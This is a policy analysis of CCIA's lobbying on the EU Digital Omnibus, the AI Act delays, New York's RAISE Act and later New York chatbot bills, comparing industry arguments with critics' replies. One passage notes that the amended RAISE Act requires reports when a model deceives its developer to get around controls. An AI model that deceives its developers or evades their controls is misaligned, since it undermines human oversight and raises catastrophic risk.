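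The EU could have avoided this delay even though the standards were late. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* (2026), a commentary by a network of digital rights groups, argues that the EU should have supported implementation with guidance, resources and enforcement instead of changing the law. The Commission can also write "common specifications" to stand in for missing standards. In the cybersecurity part of its October response, CCIA said the Commission should do so only in exceptional cases. CCIA was therefore asking for the duties to wait for standards while opposing wider use of the main substitute.

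SOMO adds that the AI Act leaves key details to private standards bodies, which industry often dominates. If so, some of the companies that wanted more time may have sat on the bodies that were running late. SOMO presents no evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the work.

The Digital Omnibus was also part of a much wider programme. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, counted around a dozen such packages since February 2025, on subjects including defence, energy, chemicals and farming. A Commission that was relaxing rules for all these industries would probably have done something for technology as well, so some delay was likely even without CCIA. Its lobbying may have affected the length and form of the delay more, but even the fixed dates were an obvious answer to complaints about uncertainty.

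### What CCIA did not get

Several of CCIA's other requests failed. In its press release on the day of the proposal, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), CCIA regretted that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk. A higher threshold would have exempted some models from the Act's heaviest duties. CCIA also regretted that the Commission had not corrected what CCIA saw as an attempt to apply EU copyright rules outside the EU. The package did not address CCIA's complaints about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate some of its largest members.

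The Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that others can detect that it is AI-generated. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market a six-month grace period after this duty began in August 2026. CCIA wanted 12 months, with new systems included. Parliament and the Council instead shortened the period to end on 2 December 2026.

They also kept the rule that providers who use the AI Act's filter to exempt their own systems from the high-risk duties must register them in a public database. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration, a change that CEO and LobbyControl had considered especially dangerous. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), CCIA criticised the deal for keeping the requirement and called the postponement of the high-risk duties "the bare minimum".

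These were real defeats on specific points, although an association has good reason to sound disappointed after a partial success, since it will want more next time. The defeats show that CCIA could not dictate the text and that legislators could distinguish a problem with the timetable from a request for less oversight.

### The data rules since January

Early in 2026 a group of member states led by Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, tried to reverse some of the Commission's proposals in the GDPR bill. By June the Council seemed ready to drop the provision on AI and legitimate interest, and several industry groups objected in a joint statement, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026). At the end of that month, according to EDRi, a minority of states led by Germany and Poland blocked the compromise text. Ireland took over the chair in July, and on 21 October the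 Council agreed on a position that includes the provision, now numbered Article 88bis.

The Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, although the Commission had wanted to narrow it. DigitalEurope had sought that change, which comes first in the January study. The data bill is not yet law. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

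Critics and industry disagree over whether Article 88bis would keep a real test of companies' interests against people's rights or reduce it to a formality. Max Schrems, the best-known campaigner at the privacy group noyb, called the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). Noyb argues that the law would assume an AI company's interest outweighs the rights of the people in its data, including people who never used its products. It says the added references to the right to object and to companies' general duties would change nothing, because those rules apply anyway. The groups behind the FEDMA statement had argued that legitimate interest still requires a company to weigh its interests against people's rights and to provide safeguards. The dispute matters most for companies that already hold decades of personal data, including several CCIA members.

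A week after the Council's decision, the two watchdogs published a second study, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026). It reports that in March 2026 Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official to say he had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and to ask for time to discuss it. The email shows that Meta was following the text closely and reacted to a setback within weeks, which a comparison of position papers can't show, but it doesn't show that Denmark changed its position as a result.

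The study's opening account of how the Council changed course discusses Meta, OpenAI and the German and Irish governments, but does not mention CCIA. Press criticism of Ireland's role has also focused on companies. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) described a reception that Google hosted in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency, with protesters across the street. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, but both were acting in their own names. The Council's text includes the legal basis that CCIA requested in October 2025, but others had requested it too.

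### Innovation and its critics

CCIA presents all these requests as a defence of innovation. Its October 2025 *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Simplification Efforts* describes five years of sweeping digital legislation and concludes that "it is time to pause, reflect, and simplify". The argument is mostly about uncertainty. When several laws define the same thing differently, or national authorities interpret one law differently, companies pay for duplicate paperwork and hold back products. CCIA's best example is that a company may have to carry out impact assessments of the same system under the GDPR, the AI Act and the law on platform work, with partly different requirements each time. Alexandre Roure, CCIA Europe's head of policy, called this complexity and uncertainty "a direct tax on Europe's competitiveness and innovation".

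The October response offers no estimate of how much innovation the AI Act prevents. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, a statement by European industry groups, cites the Commission's own analysis that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000 and up to €150,000 a year after that. Those costs could put a start-up out of business but would be negligible for Amazon or Google. CCIA nevertheless asked the EU to extend the Omnibus's relief for smaller firms to companies of every size. It argued that a system's risk depends on its use, not on the size of its provider. This is a fair point about risk, but it does not answer the argument that smaller firms need relief because they can't afford the cost.

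SOMO responds to the innovation argument by saying that the industry presents a "false dichotomy" between innovation and privacy. It was describing the debate on the Digital Services Act, in which members of the Parliament wanted to ban advertising based on tracking people online, and it names CCIA among the associations that used the argument then. It also says CCIA paid the consultancy Oxera for a report that found the Digital Markets Act would stifle Europe's digital economy. Oxera told SOMO that its conclusions were its own. SOMO describes a similar argument against the AI Act, that regulation harms competitiveness, but its examples come from DigitalEurope and a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation.

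The criticism applies to only some of CCIA's AI requests. Letting one impact assessment satisfy two laws could save money without weakening protections, if it covers everything both laws require. Abolishing the public register of self-exempted systems would also save money, but only by removing a check. CCIA calls both changes "simplification", so readers have to assess each request separately.

Others share CCIA's view that EU rules are too heavy. Mario Draghi, the economist and former president of the European Central Bank, criticised over-regulation in his 2024 report on competitiveness for the Commission and gave the AI Act as a key example. SOMO points out that he heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but from only one consumer organisation. On data protection, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary from the law-and-economics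 school, argues that the Council's drafts left too much to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The criticism from Draghi and Truth on the Market makes it harder to dismiss CCIA's argument as merely a cover for its members' interests.

By contrast, Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that good regulation is a precondition of competitiveness, because businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. He finds that a few provisions in the data bill do simplify the rules, but that more would work against the Commission's own aims. Like CCIA, he wants predictable rules. By that standard, the delay itself had a drawback, because it changed the timetable for companies that had already prepared for August 2026.

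### Who answered the January study

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to respond to allegations about them, invited eight companies and associations to reply to the January study. CCIA declined to comment, and Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond. Apple, TikTok and several other associations replied to the Centre about a different CEO publication, on social media. CCIA's refusal is not evidence for the charge. CCIA already explains in its position papers what it wanted and why, but not whom it met about the Omnibus or how its members settled on a common position.

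DigitalEurope (2026) replied in February on its own behalf and objected to the label "Big Tech" because large technology companies are a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and energy. All its corporate members pay the same fee, and each member has one vote. DigitalEurope said its GDPR proposals would clarify existing concepts without removing core safeguards, and that CEO had attributed positions to it selectively.

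The equal fees and votes are a good answer to the suggestion that a few companies buy DigitalEurope's positions. CCIA can't use this defence, because its members are technology and communications companies and it has not told the Centre how they pay or vote.

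## New York's RAISE Act and other US state AI bills

In the US states, CCIA publishes letters on individual bills, usually asking legislators to hold the bill or the governor to veto it. Its best-documented campaign was against the RAISE Act, a New York bill on the most advanced AI models, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. CCIA opposed the bill three times in just over five weeks in 2025, but the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a much weaker version after a second round of lobbying, in which CCIA played no visible part.

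### What the bill required

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train "frontier models". It defined these as models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, or smaller models trained from such a model for more than $5 million. It exempted universities doing academic research.

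Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

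Developers also had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), that showed an increased risk of such harm. Only the attorney general could sue under the Act, and could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### The letter of 12 May

CCIA first objected to the RAISE Act in a joint letter, R Street's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). The eight signatories included other industry groups, such as the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and BSA, and the think tank R Street. CCIA later wrote that it had "joined" the letter, and its website files the text under the Chamber of Progress's name, so CCIA probably did not organise it.

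The letter mainly objected that the bill imposed a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" on developers. It said annual independent audits would slow development, developers would be held responsible for misuse by third parties, and New York would become a de facto national regulator. The signatories wanted the state to act against specific misuse of AI and enforce existing laws.

"Prophylactic" is a fair description, since the bill was meant to prevent disasters before a model's release. Other parts of the letter describe the bill poorly. The letter warned that the state might have to approve models before release, but the New York State Senate's March text contained no approval step. It said the burden would fall hardest on "upstart model developers", although the main duties began at $100 million in computing costs. It also complained that fines rose with a company's headcount.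 The only such fine was up to $10,000 per employee for retaliating against whistleblowers, and the money went to the employee.

The legislature met several of the objections before it voted. The New York State Senate's 3 June version replaced fines based on computing costs with fixed limits and restricted the bill to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. The 9 June version dropped the audits and the whistleblower protections. It also limited developers' responsibility for harm by third parties to cases where the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The bill's history doesn't record who asked for these changes, but they follow the letter closely and are the best evidence that a coalition including CCIA influenced the text.

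### CCIA's own two objections

On 3 June CCIA (2025) asked the Assembly's leaders to hold the bill without a vote. It objected to liability for third parties' actions and to a clause that voided contracts shifting liability to users. It argued that both would do the most harm to open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of an open model has little contact with its users and normally relies on a licence that disclaims liability. CCIA compared such a developer to an engine maker, who is not to blame if a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes.

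The developer of an open model can't take it back after release or see what people do with it, so a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks would restrict open models more than closed ones. The bill's supporters, however, may see this lack of control as a reason to test open models more carefully before release. CCIA's point about contracts was weaker, because the clause voided only attempts to escape liability for violating the RAISE Act itself and did not affect the rest of an open-source licence.

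The 9 June version removed that clause. Eight days later CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill because it "would ban standard safeguards that protect responsible, open AI research" and eliminate developers' legal protections. The bill no longer did so, which made a central claim in CCIA's public call for a veto wrong, possibly because it had reused its earlier letter. CCIA also warned of lawsuits over harm that developers "did not cause or intend", but the Act gave private parties no right to sue and expressly let developers argue that someone else was responsible.

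### Hochul's rewrite

Lobbying of Hochul continued into December. NetChoice (2025) had sent its own veto request, arguing that the bill's standards were ambiguous and would chill research. In November, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the network spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. The San Francisco Public Press also described lobbying by Tech:NYC, a local industry group. Neither account mentions CCIA.

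Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul's opening offer in December was to replace the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, a September 2025 California law. Legislators won only a few changes to strengthen it, according to City & State (2025). On 19 December Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. The legislature passed the replacement as an amendment, which she signed in March 2026.

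| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Evidence of increased risk | Evidence of increased risk | Mostly after harm |
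| Maximum fine (first violation, later ones) | 5%, then 15% of training costs | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The San Francisco Public Press wrote that a late change to SB 53 had turned California's early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", and that New York copied the change. The description fits New York's rule on stolen model weights, which a developer now has to report only if the theft leads to death or injury. But New York's amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. It also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which the June text did not. Removing the release ban matters more than these additions, because a company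 can now publish a poor test result and still release the model.

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Industry groups had also complained that the bill was vague. Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic had called some key definitions overly broad or unclear, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

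CCIA didn't ask for Hochul's changes in its published letters. It wanted no law at all, and it wrote the letters months before SB 53 became law. Removing the release ban addressed CCIA's complaint in its May letter about rules that apply before deployment, so CCIA got part of what it had argued for. But Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the pressure during the final negotiations came from venture capitalists ("the VC community"). Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than even Tech:NYC had wanted. On this evidence, CCIA contributed to the general opposition in the spring but wasn't responsible for much of the December rewrite.

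The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul has said that New York could require further safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

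### Replies from Bores and the safety groups

Very little of the criticism names CCIA. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, mentioned CCIA's veto request in only one sentence. Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech for the rewrite of the RAISE Act, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Most other critics wrote about Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future.

Encode AI, an AI safety group that supported the bill, gave the fullest answer to the arguments in the May letter, although it addressed its rebuttal to "industry associations" in general. It correctly said that the $100 million threshold exempted start-ups. To the complaint that nobody can foresee every misuse, it replied that the bill required tests only for a few extreme dangers, and that car and drug makers also assess risks without identifying all of them. It rejected regulating only misuse, because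 prosecuting someone who has built a biological weapon comes too late for the victims. This is the best argument against the letter's preference for existing law. Encode's claim that the bill contained nothing incompatible with open models was less convincing, since a developer that found an unreasonable risk could not have released the weights.

Encode also said that the bill took account of the industry's main complaints about SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

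In August 2025 the bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, argued in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) that companies could follow rules like theirs, because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had just signed the EU's Code of Practice. This is a good reply to the May letter's claim of "unworkable burdens", but it works better against the companies than against CCIA, which had called the Code disproportionate too. Signing a voluntary code is also a smaller commitment than accepting a law with fines of up to $30 million.

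### Existing law and the patchwork

CCIA made its general case in comments to the White House in October 2025. In a summary of those comments, CCIA (2025) said that existing law can cover most aspects of AI and gives businesses certainty. It also said that states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills and that the 200 that passed could create a patchwork of conflicting rules. The summary does not ask Congress to replace state laws with one national standard, the usual remedy for a patchwork. Some CCIA members went further on their own. In June 2025, Transformer cited a *Financial Times* report that lobbyists for Google and Meta, as well as Microsoft, were pushing for a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

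The argument that existing law already covers AI harms is strongest for familiar wrongs such as fraud and employment discrimination, which remain illegal when someone uses a chatbot or other software to commit them. The argument is much weaker against the RAISE Act, which requires developers to document their tests and report dangerous incidents. Laws that punish people after they have caused harm don't produce that information.

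The patchwork of state laws is also smaller for frontier models than the total number of AI bills suggests. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions New York took from California are about 95% identical to the original. California allows 15 days for incident reports and New York 72 hours, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. New York's amendment also lets the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York aligned its law with California's by giving up most of what had made its bill stricter, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

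Safety advocates object most to a federal law that would override state AI laws without replacing them. Bores and Gounardes called a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws "abdication" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*. Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute joined teachers' and children's groups in signing The Tech Oversight Project's *Final No AI Preemption Letter* (2026). None of them was responding to CCIA specifically, but their objection applies to its position. Encode pointed out that Congress has passed almost no major technology regulation in over 20 years and still hasn't passed a general privacy law. If Congress overrode the state laws before passing its own, developers would lose their legal duty to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, perhaps for years. A federal law with equivalent duties would satisfy both sides' stated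 concerns, but CCIA does not say in its summary whether it would support one.

### Two New York bills of 2026

In July 2026 CCIA (2026) again asked Hochul for a veto, this time of S 9051, which would ban "unsafe chatbot features" for users under 18, including outputs that simulate companionship. It said the definition could cover customer service chatbots, language apps and AI tutors. This objection is reasonable, because a tutor that remembers a pupil's progress and offers encouragement could look like a companion. CCIA also wanted the bill to cover only children under 13, in line with federal privacy law. That would do more than clarify the text, because users aged 13 to 17 would lose the bill's protection.

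In the same letter, CCIA argued that New York already had a law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, and should refine "proven models" of that kind. CCIA also complained that the new bill came before anyone could measure the existing law's impact, which is inconsistent with calling that law proven.

The second bill, A 3411, would require generative AI systems to display a warning that their outputs may be inaccurate or inappropriate. In August CCIA (2026) objected that the bill set a penalty of up to $1,000 for each "instance" without saying whether an instance was a session or a single prompt. The difference is large for a service that handles millions of prompts a day, and the legislature could have resolved the ambiguity by defining the term. CCIA's constitutional objection is less well supported. CCIA said courts allow compulsory warnings only when the science is "absolute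 and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes, but its footnotes cite blog posts and commentary instead of court decisions. A warning that chatbots can be wrong also does not seem scientifically controversial.
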